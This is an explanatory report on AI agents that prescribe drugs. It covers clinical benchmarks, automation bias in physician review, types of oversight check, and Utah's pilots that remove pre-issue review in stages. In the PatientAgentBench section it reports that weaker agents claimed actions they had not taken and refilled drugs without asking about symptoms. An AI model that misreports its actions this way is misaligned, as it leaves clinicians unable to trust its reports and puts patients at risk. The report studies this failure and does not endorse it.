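These agents worked for a clinician. In *PatientAgentBench*, Vatanparvar, Joshi and colleagues (2026) at Amazon Health AI tested agents that deal with patients directly, which is closer to how consumer prescribing products work. They gave ten models the same 1,200 scenarios in July 2026. A language model played the patient, and the agent could use 15 tools, including ones to request refills and new prescriptions. The agent saw the patient's record but had to ask the reason for the visit. Some simulated patients played down their symptoms or forgot details.

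A panel of language models scored each conversation against 102 criteria, and its scores were close to those of licensed clinicians 79–93% of the time. The models being tested differed most on triage, or judging how urgently a patient needs care. The weakest passed in 32% of conversations and the strongest in 88%. Agents often carried out an administrative request without first asking about symptoms. For example, an agent might refill a prescription without finding out that the patient had new chest pain. On clinical safety and correct tool use, the best models failed in 1–3% of cases, while the weakest failed often and reported actions they had not taken.

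A failure rate of 1–3% would still be high for a service with a million users, but Vatanparvar and colleagues deliberately chose difficult scenarios. Two-thirds involve several conditions or many drugs. An agent that only renews stable prescriptions would handle fewer such cases, so its failure rate could well be lower.

### Advice graded by possible harm

A benchmark that counts completed tasks scores a forgotten leaflet the same as a fatal dose. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) instead graded each recommendation by how much harm it could do. The models gave written advice and placed no orders, so the results measure clinical judgement but not errors in using tools.

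The benchmark has 100 cases from real requests for specialist advice, each with ten variants that change details but not the right answer. Physicians rated 4,249 possible actions, such as starting a drug or ordering a test, on a nine-point scale that covers both doing something inappropriate and failing to do something necessary. Three physicians rated each action, and an error counted as severe only if all three agreed.

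In the current version of their study, Wu and colleagues used automated tests from May and June 2026 to compare 20 language models and four clinical tools that look up medical references before they answer. Following the advice exactly could have caused severe harm in 2.9% of cases for the best system and 24.6% for the worst. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. The four clinical tools did better as a group than the best general-purpose models.

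Wu and colleagues also scored an imaginary adviser that recommends nothing. It had the potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, a higher rate than any model's. So an agent isn't necessarily safe when it holds back. For a patient who can't see a specialist for months, flawed advice may be better than none.

The omission figure may overstate the problem. The grading software often counted an action as missing if the advice implied it without stating it, and many omissions involved counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might handle separately. Still, agents in *PhysicianBench* also tended to leave things out.

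### One fault, thousands of patients

Copies of an AI agent share a model, a set of instructions and the code that connects them to the patient record, so a fault in any of these affects every patient with the feature that triggers it. When one doctor misremembers a dose, by contrast, a colleague probably remembers it correctly.

Suppose an agent handles 200,000 renewals a year, and 1% are for patients who have their blood tests at a laboratory whose results the agent's tool can't read. The agent would work from old results in 2,000 renewals. It could still be right in 99% of renewals, so a quick look at its average accuracy would not reveal the problem. A model update could introduce a similar fault on the same day at every clinic that uses the model.

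The *PhysicianBench* results suggest that agents' failures do cluster like this, because GPT-5.5 tended to pass or fail the same tasks each time. It completed 46% of tasks on a single attempt. If every task were equally hard and chance alone decided each attempt, it would fail all three of its attempts on about 0.54³, or 16%, of tasks and succeed on all three on about 10%. It actually failed all three on about 43% of tasks and succeeded on all three on 28%.

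This is compatible with the erratic orders that Bellibatlu and colleagues found. A model can be consistently bad at treating a certain kind of patient but make a different mistake each time. A search of past orders for the same fault should therefore probably cover every patient with the triggering feature, not just the orders that match the first mistake.

Using a second model as a check helps only partly. When Ghafouri combined six models to spot planted errors, the group did little better than the best model alone, because the models tended to miss the same errors. Wu and colleagues got somewhat better results from teams of models made by different companies, provided a strong model did the final review.

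Shared faults are, however, easier to fix than human ones. Once engineers find the unreadable laboratory results, they can correct the tool for all 2,000 patients at once, whereas retraining several hundred doctors takes months and never fully works.

### An agent that prescribed to real patients

Almost all of this evidence comes from simulations, but in a Chinese trial, an algorithm called daGOAT prescribed for people who had received blood stem cells from a half-matched donor. Chen, Cao and colleagues report the trial in *Autonomous artificial intelligence prescribing a drug to prevent severe acute graft-versus-host disease*. In graft-versus-host disease, the donor's immune cells attack the patient's body, and the severe form can be fatal.

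The algorithm is a prediction model built for this one task and is much narrower than the language-model agents in the benchmarks. According to *Physician-complementing artificial intelligence in haematology*, it followed more than 140 changing measurements for each patient. It then chose a dose of ruxolitinib, a drug that dampens the immune response. BiotechHunter's *Prevention of Severe Acute Graft-versus-host Disease in Adult Patients*, a copy of the trial's registry entry, lists doses of 5 mg twice a day for patients at high predicted risk and 2.5 mg twice a day for those at moderate risk. Ruxolitinib can lower blood counts, and the entry allowed halving the dose or stopping the drug if a patient's white cells fell dangerously low. The trial ran from January 2023 to December 2024 with 115 participants.

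Most doctors and patients accepted the algorithm's prescriptions, but they were free to change or refuse them, so "autonomous" overstates its independence. *Factors Affecting the Receptiveness of Chinese Internists and Surgeons* (Shen, Gong and colleagues, 2025), a later survey by members of the same team, defines AI prescribing as a process in which the order goes through automatically if the physician thinks it is safe, reasonable and economical. This definition still includes a form of physician review before the order is issued.

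The trial also had only one arm, as planned in its protocol, Institute of Hematology & Blood Diseases Hospital's *A prospective, single-arm clinical trial of prevention of severe acute graft-versus-host disease* (2024). Without a control group, it can't establish whether patients did better than they would have if doctors had chosen the drug without the algorithm. Shen and colleagues call it a proof of concept. It shows that a hospital can build an algorithm into the care of very sick patients and that staff will mostly follow it, but it reveals little about how such a system would perform if nobody could refuse its orders. Zavaleta-Monestel and colleagues similarly argue that current evidence on medical agents in general may support supervised use in selected workflows but not autonomous prescribing.

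### Compared with doctors

Doctors also make many prescribing errors. In the EQUIP study of 2009, pharmacists at 19 hospitals in north-west England checked about 124,000 medication orders and found errors in roughly 9%. Fewer than 2% of the faulty orders were potentially lethal, and staff corrected almost all the errors before they reached a patient. The PRACtICe study of 2012 looked at about 6,000 prescriptions from English general practices and found a prescribing or monitoring error in about 5% and a severe error in about 1 in 550.

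These figures are not comparable with the 54% of *PhysicianBench* tasks that GPT-5.5 failed. The English studies counted errors per order, while a *PhysicianBench* task has nearly seven checkpoints on average and fails if the agent misses any of them. An agent that got each checkpoint right 89% of the time, independently of the others, would complete about 46% of tasks. Its 11% error rate per checkpoint would still not be a rate of wrong orders, because many checkpoints concern notes and reasoning.

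Models do well when they are compared with doctors on the same cases, which is a fairer test. In a randomised study by Wu and colleagues, 101 American generalist physicians each wrote plans for six *NOHARM* cases. They could use GPT-5.4 for some cases, any resource for others, and only conventional references for the rest. Access to AI improved their scores, but they still scored below the leading models working alone. They often left out the model's good suggestions. If they had added all of them, their plans would have scored higher than both their original plans and the model's, so the doctors evidently contributed something the model had missed.

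That result is good evidence for AI advice, but weaker evidence for letting an agent sign orders. The cases were written consultations on difficult outpatient problems, and nobody had to find the right kidney result in a messy record. Wu and colleagues also added clarifying details so that each case contained enough information to answer.

*A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025) describes a trial covering 39,849 visits to 15 clinics in Nairobi. Clinicians with an AI safety check built into their record system made 13% fewer treatment errors than colleagues without it. The trial detected no harm from the AI's advice, and short-term patient-reported outcomes did not differ significantly between the groups. The AI in this trial checked clinicians' decisions, whereas an ordering agent acts first, and the clinician who checks later may miss its mistake.

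Simulations leave out much of what determines whether a wrong order hurts someone. Benchmarks normally don't include pharmacists who phone to question a dose or patients who take their tablets incorrectly, so an agent can look more or less dangerous than it would be in a clinic. *Toward Workflow-Aware Benchmarking for Healthcare NLP Agents* (2026) argues that scores from a simulated workflow support claims only about the simulated episodes, and that claims about patient safety need prospective studies with real staff.

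Benchmarks are also too small to measure rare severe errors. The PRACtICe study found a severe error in 1 in 550 prescriptions by English general practitioners. An agent with the same error rate would make no severe errors in a test of 100 prescriptions about five times out of six, and an agent several times worse could easily pass the same test. Utah's pilots can gather larger numbers from real prescriptions, but their main measure so far is concordance with clinicians, and a clinician can agree with an order that later harms the patient.

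## What review is, and when an order can do without it

Most proposals for prescribing agents rely on human review to catch the errors that testing misses. "Human review" can mean reading the chart before an order goes out or looking at one order in ten a month later, and these protect patients to very different degrees.

### Five kinds of check

| Check | When it happens | Harm it can prevent | What it tends to miss |
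|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-issue review: a qualified person checks the order | Before the order can take effect | Any harm from the order, starting with the first dose | Errors the reviewer overlooks, and orders the agent never drafted |
| Hard stop: a fixed software rule blocks the order or hands it to a person | Before the order can take effect | The same, but only for faults that someone wrote a rule for | Faults nobody predicted |
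| Pharmacist verification | After signing, before the pharmacy releases the drug | Harm from drugs, but not from tests | Problems that appear only in records the pharmacist can't see |
| Retrospective review: a qualified person checks every order | After the order has taken effect | Harm that builds up over several doses | Harm from the first dose |
| Sample review: a qualified person checks a fraction of orders | After the order has taken effect | Harm to later patients from a fault that keeps recurring | Most one-off errors |

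Retrospective review prevents more harm the sooner it happens. *As Utah gives AI the power to prescribe some drugs* (Nolan, 2026) reports Doctronic's statement that a patient can go from opening the chat to having a prescription waiting at the pharmacy in under 30 minutes. A reviewer who reads the orders the next morning may find that the patient has already taken the first tablet.

Sample review mainly protects future patients. If a reviewer checks a random 10% of orders, any single faulty order has a 90% chance of going unchecked. If *n* orders share a fault, the chance that the sample includes at least one of them is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which passes 90% at 22 orders. If the reviewer recognises the fault only half the time, a 90% chance of catching it takes 45 orders. A hospital could therefore learn from sampling that its agent can't read one laboratory's results, but probably only after the agent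 had made the mistake with a few dozen patients.

### A signature without a check

Zavaleta-Monestel and colleagues point out that "human-in-the-loop" can describe anything from quickly acknowledging an alert to making an independent clinical assessment. In their view, real oversight requires time, information, training, a way to escalate, and an institution that supports staff who overrule the system. A workable definition, proposed but not in force, is that a person has checked an order if they have looked at the facts that could make it unsafe for this patient, judged the order against those facts, and had the power to stop it.

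By this definition, a prescription that carries a doctor's name but that no doctor has read is unreviewed, as with Nolla's acne prescriptions in Utah. The name may still be useful, since it gives the pharmacist someone to call and may settle who is legally responsible, but it doesn't correct a wrong dose. A standing order also lets treatment begin before a doctor reads anything, but a trained nurse first checks the patient against written criteria.

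An order that a doctor approves in two seconds is harder to classify. Two seconds may be enough to confirm that the draft matches the doctor's instructions if the doctor has just examined the patient, looked at the kidney results and told the agent what to draft. But a doctor working through a queue of patients they have never met can't open the blood results in that time, so they are approving the order without reviewing it. To help tell these cases apart, a hospital could check which results the doctor opened before approving the order, although opening a result doesn't prove that the doctor thought about it.

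Some systems approve an order when the reviewer doesn't respond. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes software at an eye, ear, nose and throat hospital in Shanghai that sends some disputed prescriptions to a pharmacist. If the pharmacist doesn't respond within 30 seconds, the software lets the prescription through. About 21% of the 1,384 prescriptions sent to pharmacists in 2024 timed out, so no pharmacist reviewed them.

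### How well doctors catch an AI's errors

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's recommendation despite evidence against it. Most trials of automation bias with language models use written cases, so they test how doctors judge advice rather than how they approve real orders.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which 46 physicians in dermatology answered 16 questions each. They first answered alone, then saw an AI's answer with its sources and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 71% to 83%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but abandoned 23 right ones.

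In 48 of the decisions, the physician was right at first and the AI was wrong, which is when a reviewer matters most. The physicians kept their own answer in 31 of these cases (65%). They kept it in only 8 of the 23 cases where they thought a source supported the AI's wrong answer, compared with 23 of the 25 where no source seemed to. With so few cases this is tentative, but an agent that justifies a bad order with a plausible reference could be harder to catch than one that gives no reason. A doctor who opens a finished draft may also be easier to sway than these physicians, who had their own answer before they saw the AI's.

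Warnings can help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 72 doctors worked through six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted serious errors in three of the six. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic light for each case, which combined the ratings of three other language models. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). But the benefit depends on the other models detecting the error, and Ghafouri found that models tend to miss the same ones.

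An earlier trial measured the damage from planted errors more directly. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports on 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Doctors who could consult correct advice from ChatGPT-4o scored 84.9% on average. Those whose advice contained errors in three of six cases scored 73.3%, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. If the whole difference came from the three flawed cases, scores on those cases were about 28 points lower. Consulting ChatGPT was optional, and about 70% of participants did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

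*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the share fell from 80% to 20%.

Of these experiments, the one closest to ordering took place in a simulated intensive care unit. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* reports that doctors prescribed fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), then saw an AI's suggested doses, some of which were unsafe. They changed their prescription in 46% of trials. Doctors whose own first dose was unusual were not significantly more likely to accept an unsafe suggestion, so a hospital probably could not find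 good reviewers by choosing doctors who prescribe typical doses.

None of these percentages applies directly to a clinic. The researchers planted errors in a third to a half of the cases that mattered, and a reviewer who sees one severe error in several hundred orders may be less alert. Wu and colleagues similarly argue that a model's high accuracy can make people more likely to accept its errors. But doctors may take more care when a real patient could be hurt.

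### Drafts and alerts

AI-drafted messages to patients resemble agent-drafted orders because in both cases a doctor reads the text and presses a button. In *Editing with AI*, Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025) watched nine eye doctors answer 144 questions about cataract surgery. The drafts were mostly accurate, but the doctors showed some automation bias. When they told the model what to change instead of editing the drafts themselves, they did less work but their answers contained more errors. In a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, 20 American primary care doctors answered messages using AI drafts, four of which contained planted errors. Most of the doctors missed each error, and they sent more than a third of the flawed drafts unedited.

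Doctors do better in some other drafting tasks. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in health care, cites evidence that human review cut the share of speech-recognition notes with clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, one AI draft listed a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians removed them, and the one who didn't was the least experienced.

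Reviewers have more trouble with omissions, because they must notice what is missing. This seriously weakens any plan to have doctors approve an agent's orders, since most of the severe errors in AI advice were omissions. Reviewers can find a missing test by going through the patient's problems and drugs and asking what each one needs, but this takes longer.

Reviewers who see too many warnings dismiss many of them, as software alerts show. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* counted 101,492 drug allergy alerts in 2023. Clinicians overrode 98.9% of them, including 98.5% of the alerts about life-threatening reactions. Many overrides were probably right, because records often list an ordinary side effect, such as nausea, as an allergy. But clinicians who dismiss nearly every alert may also dismiss the rare important one. *Using shared clinical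 decision support to reduce adverse drug events* reports that override rates for drug interaction alerts range from 49% to 96% across health systems.

Alerts work much better when clinicians can't dismiss them. The Shanghai software flagged 123,914 prescriptions in 2024, all of them written by human doctors:

| What the software did | Prescriptions flagged | Share that doctors did not issue |
|---|---|---|
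| Showed a reminder | 52,146 | 1% |
| Required a change or a written reason | 68,341 | 54% |
| Required a change | 3,427 | 97% |

The hospital used different responses for different problems, so the type of alert may not explain the whole gap. Hard stops also depend on the quality of their rules. Tang and colleagues report that from January to March, the software flagged two to four prescriptions a month for a wrong dose of mometasone, a nasal spray. After pharmacists revised the rule for children in April, it flagged 3,022 in May. Doctors had presumably been writing similar prescriptions before the rule changed.

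Even when a reviewer catches an error, the agent may not fix it. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026) compared ways of telling a clinical AI that it had made a mistake. In hospital cases, the AI resolved 24% of its first errors with no intervention and 26% after a bare rejection. A structured correction raised this to 74%, but a new potentially unsafe problem followed in 28% of cases. A reviewer who sends an order back should check the new draft as carefully as the old one, or write the order themselves.

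### Should every high-risk order need review?

The argument that no agent should sign a high-risk order without pre-issue review has four premises:

1. Agents make severe errors.
2. Reviewers catch enough of those errors to matter.
3. Waiting for a reviewer does less harm than the errors the reviewer prevents.
4. Nothing else would prevent the harm in time.

Agents and doctors both make severe errors, and the leading models now outscore generalist physicians on written consultations. A physician who is weaker than the agent overall can still be a useful reviewer if the two fail on different cases. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) argues that failing on different cases is the deciding condition for any second reader.

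Suppose an agent would be wrong in 2% of cases and a doctor working alone in 5%. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 0.1% of cases. If the doctor is wrong whenever the agent is, both are wrong in 2%, and review catches none of the agent's errors. How doctors get their information affects which is closer to the truth. In the earlier enoxaparin example, a doctor who opens the laboratory results sees a creatinine of 1.6, while a doctor who reads only the agent's summary sees 0.8 and approves the double dose.

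The argument assumes that **reviewers catch enough errors**, and the automation bias trials are the strongest evidence against it. Review may give false reassurance if doctors defer to wrong advice, and a reviewer can also replace a correct order with a wrong one. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes two randomised trials in which doctors working with AI did not automatically outperform AI alone.

Still, those trials tested doctors who were using AI to solve a case, not checking an order against a record. A reviewer can phone the patient or open a scanned letter that the agent's tools can't read. Catching half the severe errors would also be valuable, though people expect far more when they hear that a doctor approves every order. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists ways to keep reviewers from approving recommendations without scrutiny. Reviewers can record their own judgement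 before they see the recommendation and give reasons for agreeing as well as disagreeing. Managers can limit the workload and audit a sample of approvals.

AI can help the reviewer too. In *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care*, a language model flagged all 206 patients whom a clinician judged to have a significant prescribing problem. But it correctly identified every problem in only 59% of those patients, so it was more useful for deciding which patients to review than what to do for them.

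**Waiting does less harm.** If an agent handles 200,000 renewals a year and each takes two minutes to check properly, review takes about 6,700 staff hours a year, or roughly four full-time clinicians. A clinic that can't hire them will have a queue, and patients in it may run out of their drugs.

The trade-off can be written as a simple condition. If all the harms are about equally severe, review is worthwhile when

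p × c > w + d

where p is the chance that the agent's order would cause serious harm, c is the share of those orders that the reviewer stops, w is the chance that the reviewer causes serious harm by changing or blocking a correct order, and d is the chance that waiting causes serious harm.

Suppose one order in 500 would cause serious harm and a reviewer stops half of these. Review then prevents serious harm in one order per 1,000. Suppose also that going without apixaban raises a patient's yearly risk of stroke by four percentage points, or about 1 in 9,000 for each missed day. If the reviewer introduces no new errors, review is clearly worthwhile when it delays treatment by one day, but after nine days the delay does as much harm as the review prevents. These figures are invented, but they show why the value of review depends on staffing as well as on the agent.

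Delay is a weaker objection to review for most new prescriptions. A patient starting methotrexate for arthritis can usually wait a day. For a renewal, a clinic could let the agent supply a few days of tablets while the full order waits for review, which would limit the gap in treatment and the damage from a wrong dose. In an emergency, waiting may do more harm than a wrong order would, but emergency teams already have standing orders and staff at the bedside.

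**Nothing else would prevent the harm in time.** Hard stops, pharmacists and monitoring may be enough for some orders. The hard stop for daily methotrexate, for example, probably works better than a tired reviewer. But a dose limit would not catch the enoxaparin error, and a rule that would catch it exists only if somebody predicted the fault. An agent that can order hundreds of drugs can go wrong in more ways than anyone is likely to predict.

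### Automated insulin pumps

A rule that a person must review every dose of a high-alert drug would ban automated insulin pumps, which work well and which many people with type 1 diabetes use. No clinician approves each dose. A sensor under the skin measures glucose about every five minutes, and software predicts the coming level and raises, lowers or pauses the flow of insulin. With most systems, the user still has to enter meals.

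The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the first of these hybrid systems in 2016. In a six-month trial published in 2019, 168 people with type 1 diabetes used either an automated system or an ordinary pump with a glucose sensor. The automated group's glucose was in the target range 61% of the time at the start and 71% during the trial, while the other group's stayed at 59%.

The pump defeats two premises of the argument. Waiting for a clinician every five minutes would make the treatment impossible, and the pump has other ways to prevent harm in time. A general ordering agent lacks most of them:

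| What makes the pump acceptable | Insulin pump | General ordering agent |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow task | Adjusts one drug toward one target | Chooses among many drugs and tests for many conditions |
| Dose limits | Has caps and settings that fit this user | Faces general limits, which let through an ordinary dose that is wrong for this patient |
| Constant measurement | Gets a new reading within minutes and can correct a small error before it grows | Often relies on a blood test from weeks ago, and has no continuous sensor for bleeding or bone marrow damage |
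| Fallback mode | Returns to a preset rate and sounds an alarm if the sensor fails | Has no dose that is safe for everyone, so it must hand over to a person who may not be available |

As with a standing order, people review the pump before it gives any insulin. The FDA assesses the device, and a clinician prescribes it and usually helps choose the settings.

Pumps can still fail. In 2024, after more than 200 reports of injuries, Tandem Diabetes Care recalled a version of a phone app that could drain its pump's battery and stop the insulin. The fault was not in the dosing algorithm, so a hospital that copies this approach would also need to test the connecting software.

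A clinical agent could meet the four conditions for some tasks. For example, it might order magnesium replacement for hospital patients on heart monitors, under a written protocol that sets a maximum dose, requires a new blood test after each dose and has a nurse take over if a result is missing. An exception would be reasonable there, but it would cover only that task. If the same agent chose an anticoagulant from its reading of the notes, the order would still need review before it was issued.

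### What clinicians and developers say

Medical organisations mostly oppose unreviewed prescribing. John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, told Nolan that "physicians must remain responsible for clinical decisions", including routine ones. The American Psychiatric Association is more selective, calling for human oversight of higher-risk prescribing decisions and independent clinical validation before widespread use. It is particularly worried about psychiatric drugs, because the signs that a dose needs changing are often subtle shifts in mood or behaviour that a questionnaire can miss.

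In an editorial, three hospital pharmacists in Costa Rica (Zavaleta-Monestel and colleagues) go further and would require both a pharmacist and a prescriber to approve any new treatment or dose change that an AI system proposes. The editorial does not represent the position of a professional body. They also warn that checking AI output on top of existing duties could increase pharmacists' workload and reduce protection for patients.

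Developers argue that review should shrink as an agent proves itself. Doctronic says its system agrees with clinicians 99.2% of the time, and under the company's agreement with Utah, review moves in stages from before a prescription is issued to after. According to Nolan, Doctronic's founders hope to move on to new prescriptions in low-risk situations, such as antibiotics. Zavaleta-Monestel and colleagues name antimicrobials among the drugs that AI should never start on its own, so the two sides disagree about both which prescriptions are low-risk and who should check them.

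*The Clinician's Veto* (LaRocco, Tan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 136 American prescribers, three-quarters of them physicians, about AI that issues prescriptions without a clinician's sign-off. Support was 5% or lower for all new prescriptions and for refills of high-risk drugs. For refills of low-risk drugs, it was 23.5% for patients without complex medical problems and 14% for patients with them. Most respondents worked in one university hospital system, and people with strong views may have been more likely to answer. The survey also measures what clinicians would accept, which may differ from what is safest for patients.

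Two-thirds of the respondents would not permit AI prescribing unless the agent stopped and called a clinician whenever its confidence fell below a set level. They rated this safeguard much more highly if the confidence was calibrated, meaning that the agent is right about 90% of the time when its confidence is 90%. Only 5% wanted AI companies to set the level. Most preferred an organisation such as a regulator or an independent clinical board.

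The clinicians also wanted different things from the agent depending on why its output was uncertain. If the evidence supported several treatments, 71% wanted to see the options side by side. If the agent had data on too few similar patients, 47% wanted it to show the clinical data without making a recommendation, which would at least reduce automation bias.

In their written comments, respondents worried most about liability. Aránguiz Dias and colleagues found that doctors in the United States can be blamed both for following harmful AI advice and for ignoring helpful advice, a legal position they call a "double bind". In LaRocco and colleagues' hypothetical cases of patient harm, respondents assigned more responsibility to organisations than to individuals. They accepted more responsibility themselves when the agent had reported low confidence and a clinician had then agreed with the order.

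If an agent requested review only when it was unsure, reviewers would have fewer orders to check, but the agent would decide which orders a person sees. An agent that reads the wrong creatinine result has no reason to doubt its dose, and good calibration on average would not reveal that mistake. LaRocco and colleagues treat calibrated confidence as a minimum requirement. For high-risk orders, it could supplement a fixed rule about which orders need review, but could not safely replace one.

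## Utah's AI prescribing pilots: removing review in stages

Utah is running the fullest real-world test of AI prescribing without prior review. The state has agreements with four companies whose agents prescribe to its residents. Doctronic, Legion Health and August AI renew prescriptions that a clinician wrote, and Nolla Health starts new treatment for acne. At first, doctors read every prescription before it reaches a pharmacy. If the agent does well, they read prescriptions only after the pharmacy has them, and eventually only a sample. The results published by mid-2026 come from Doctronic's first stage, so they show how often doctors agree with an agent but not what happens to patients when doctors stop checking.

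### The legal waiver

Utah treats prescribing without a licence as unlawful conduct, and software can't hold a licence. In 2024 the Utah Legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can offer companies "regulatory mitigation", an agreement that relaxes a state rule for one product for a limited time. The agency that enforces the rule must also sign the agreement, and for prescribing that is the Division of Professional Licensing.

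In October 2025, Doctronic signed a 12-month agreement with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and the Division. The Division agreed not to take action over renewals that Doctronic's AI authorises, as long as the company follows the terms. It also agreed not to pursue the doctor named on a renewal for unlawful or unprofessional conduct, if being the named prescriber was that doctor's only role. In its public FAQ, the Office describes the licensing standards for such doctors as "untouched", which is hard to reconcile with the protection the agreement gives them.

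The waiver limits only the state's own enforcement. An injured patient can still sue, and federal law still applies. According to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), federal law technically doesn't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions either, but the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene. The pilots therefore also depend on the FDA continuing not to intervene.

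### How Doctronic handles a renewal

A patient who has run out of refills goes through five steps on Doctronic's website:

1. The patient creates an account and proves their identity through an outside service such as CLEAR or ID.me. This makes it harder to collect extra refills under several names.
2. The patient photographs the pill bottle or an old label. Software reads the drug and dose and matches the name to the patient. If it can't, the request ends there.
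3. The system checks Surescripts, a network that holds pharmacies' dispensing records. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule, the case goes to a clinician licensed in Utah.
4. The AI asks what the drug is for, whether it is working, and about side effects, other drugs, allergies, recent illness and monitoring tests.
5. The AI compares the answers with clinical guidelines. It then either approves a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or escalates the case to a physician.

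The pharmacist can see that an AI produced the renewal and can send it back to a Doctronic physician. The patient can ask for a human at any point. Doctronic limits how many times a patient can renew a drug before seeing a clinician, though the main text of its proposal doesn't specify the limit. The company charged $4 per renewal at launch, according to *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* in Becker's Hospital Review.

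Apart from the Surescripts dispensing record, almost all of the AI's information about a patient's health comes from the patient. The record shows what pharmacies dispensed, but not blood results, diagnoses or a hospital doctor's decision to stop a drug. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) acknowledges that this kind of information matters most in chronic illness, which is what Doctronic's renewals are for.

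The office also points out that ordinary renewals are often based on little more information. A doctor covering for a colleague may approve a queue of requests without looking closely at recent tests. Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill without the prescriber's authorisation, for 30 days or the quantity last dispensed. This is a fair reply to comparisons between the AI and an ideal doctor, but an emergency refill is meant to cover a temporary gap, while Doctronic's service can become the patient's regular source of the drug.

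### Three phases, and benchmarks without numbers

The signed agreement reduces review in three phases:

- In phase one, covering the first 250 patients, a licensed physician reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
- In phase two, covering the next 1,000 patients, the AI sends renewals itself and physicians review every decision afterwards.
- In phase three, physicians review 5–10% of renewals each month. They also analyse escalated cases every quarter and the whole system every year.

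The agreement sets no deadline for the reviews in phase two. State officials later told the medical board that these reviews would happen "soon" after the AI issues the prescription.

The agreement also lists what Doctronic must measure in each phase. Phase one covers the share of requests the AI approves, how often physicians agree with it, and how often the prescription reaches the pharmacy's system. Phase two adds how often patients and pharmacists ask for a human, and phase three adds patient satisfaction and speed. The office says in its FAQ that an AI tool ordinarily has to meet a numeric agreement rate before review is reduced, but the signed agreement sets no number for any of these benchmarks, so it doesn't establish whether 91% agreement is a pass or a fail.

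The benchmarks don't measure harm to patients either. Doctronic must separately report any bad outcome "of which [it] becomes aware", but a patient who goes to hospital with a bleed may never tell Doctronic.

The office has since changed the rule for leaving phase one, which originally set a limit of 250 patients across all drugs. Doctronic could have reached that limit mostly with blood pressure tablets, then left phase one for anticoagulants too, after doctors had reviewed hardly any anticoagulant renewals. Now each medication group advances separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group and with the office's approval. Becker's Hospital Review described the per-group limit as early as January 2026, so the stricter rule may have applied to Doctronic from near the start.

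If the groups match the categories in Doctronic's formulary, there are at least nine, and physicians would read at least 2,250 prescriptions before every group had advanced. This is an improvement, but the same problem can recur within a group. The 250 cardiovascular renewals could be mostly amlodipine and atorvastatin, with hardly any hydralazine, a less common blood pressure drug. Drawing conclusions about rare errors from 250 cases is a separate statistical problem.

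### Legion, Nolla and August AI

Later agreements are more exact. The Legion terms come from a Utah Department of Commerce summary, and the Nolla terms come from the office's FAQ.

| | Doctronic | Legion Health | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Renews about 190 common drugs | Renews psychiatric maintenance drugs, such as antidepressants | Diagnoses milder acne and prescribes treatments for the skin |
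| Review before issue | One physician, for 250 prescriptions per medication group | One physician, for 250 requests | Two physicians, for hundreds of cases |
| Needed to advance | Benchmarks without numbers, and state approval | Agreement above 98% | Agreement of at least 95% and no missed hard stops |
| Review after issue | Every renewal, for 1,000 patients | Every renewal, for 1,000 requests | Weekly |
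| Needed to advance | Benchmarks without numbers | Agreement above 99% | No figure in the FAQ |
| Long-term review | 5–10% a month | Random monthly sample | At least 10% a month, plus every reported adverse event or disagreement |

Legion's thresholds are strict, allowing at most four disagreements in 250 requests (above 98% agreement) and at most nine in 1,000 (above 99%). Its agent's task is also narrow. It can't renew benzodiazepines, antipsychotics or controlled drugs. Patients must be stable and must not have been in a psychiatric hospital in the past year, according to PYMNTS's *Legion Health AI Cleared to Provide Faster Refills for Utah Patients*.

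The agent must hand over to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, mania, pregnancy or severe side effects. That stops the renewal, but it may not get the patient help quickly. TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* reports that urgent cases should reach a clinician's queue within 24 business hours. If a business day has eight hours, a report of suicidal thoughts could take three working days to reach the queue.

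Nolla's pilot is the only one of the four that starts new treatment. Bruce (2026) reported on 5 October, in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, that the service costs from $4.99 a month. The agent can prescribe skin treatments such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid, but no tablets. It must block or escalate anyone who is under 18, pregnant, breastfeeding or severely affected. In the first stage, two independent physicians must approve each prescription before it goes out. From the second stage, the agent can send prescriptions that no doctor has read. A severe adverse event would return the service to full physician review.

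Nolla's combination of a 95% threshold and a ban on missed hard stops is probably a better design than Legion's, although the threshold itself looks more lenient. Two good dermatologists may choose different creams for the same face, and the difference matters little. Prescribing to a pregnant patient whom the rules exclude is a serious error, but a single percentage would count each case as one disagreement.

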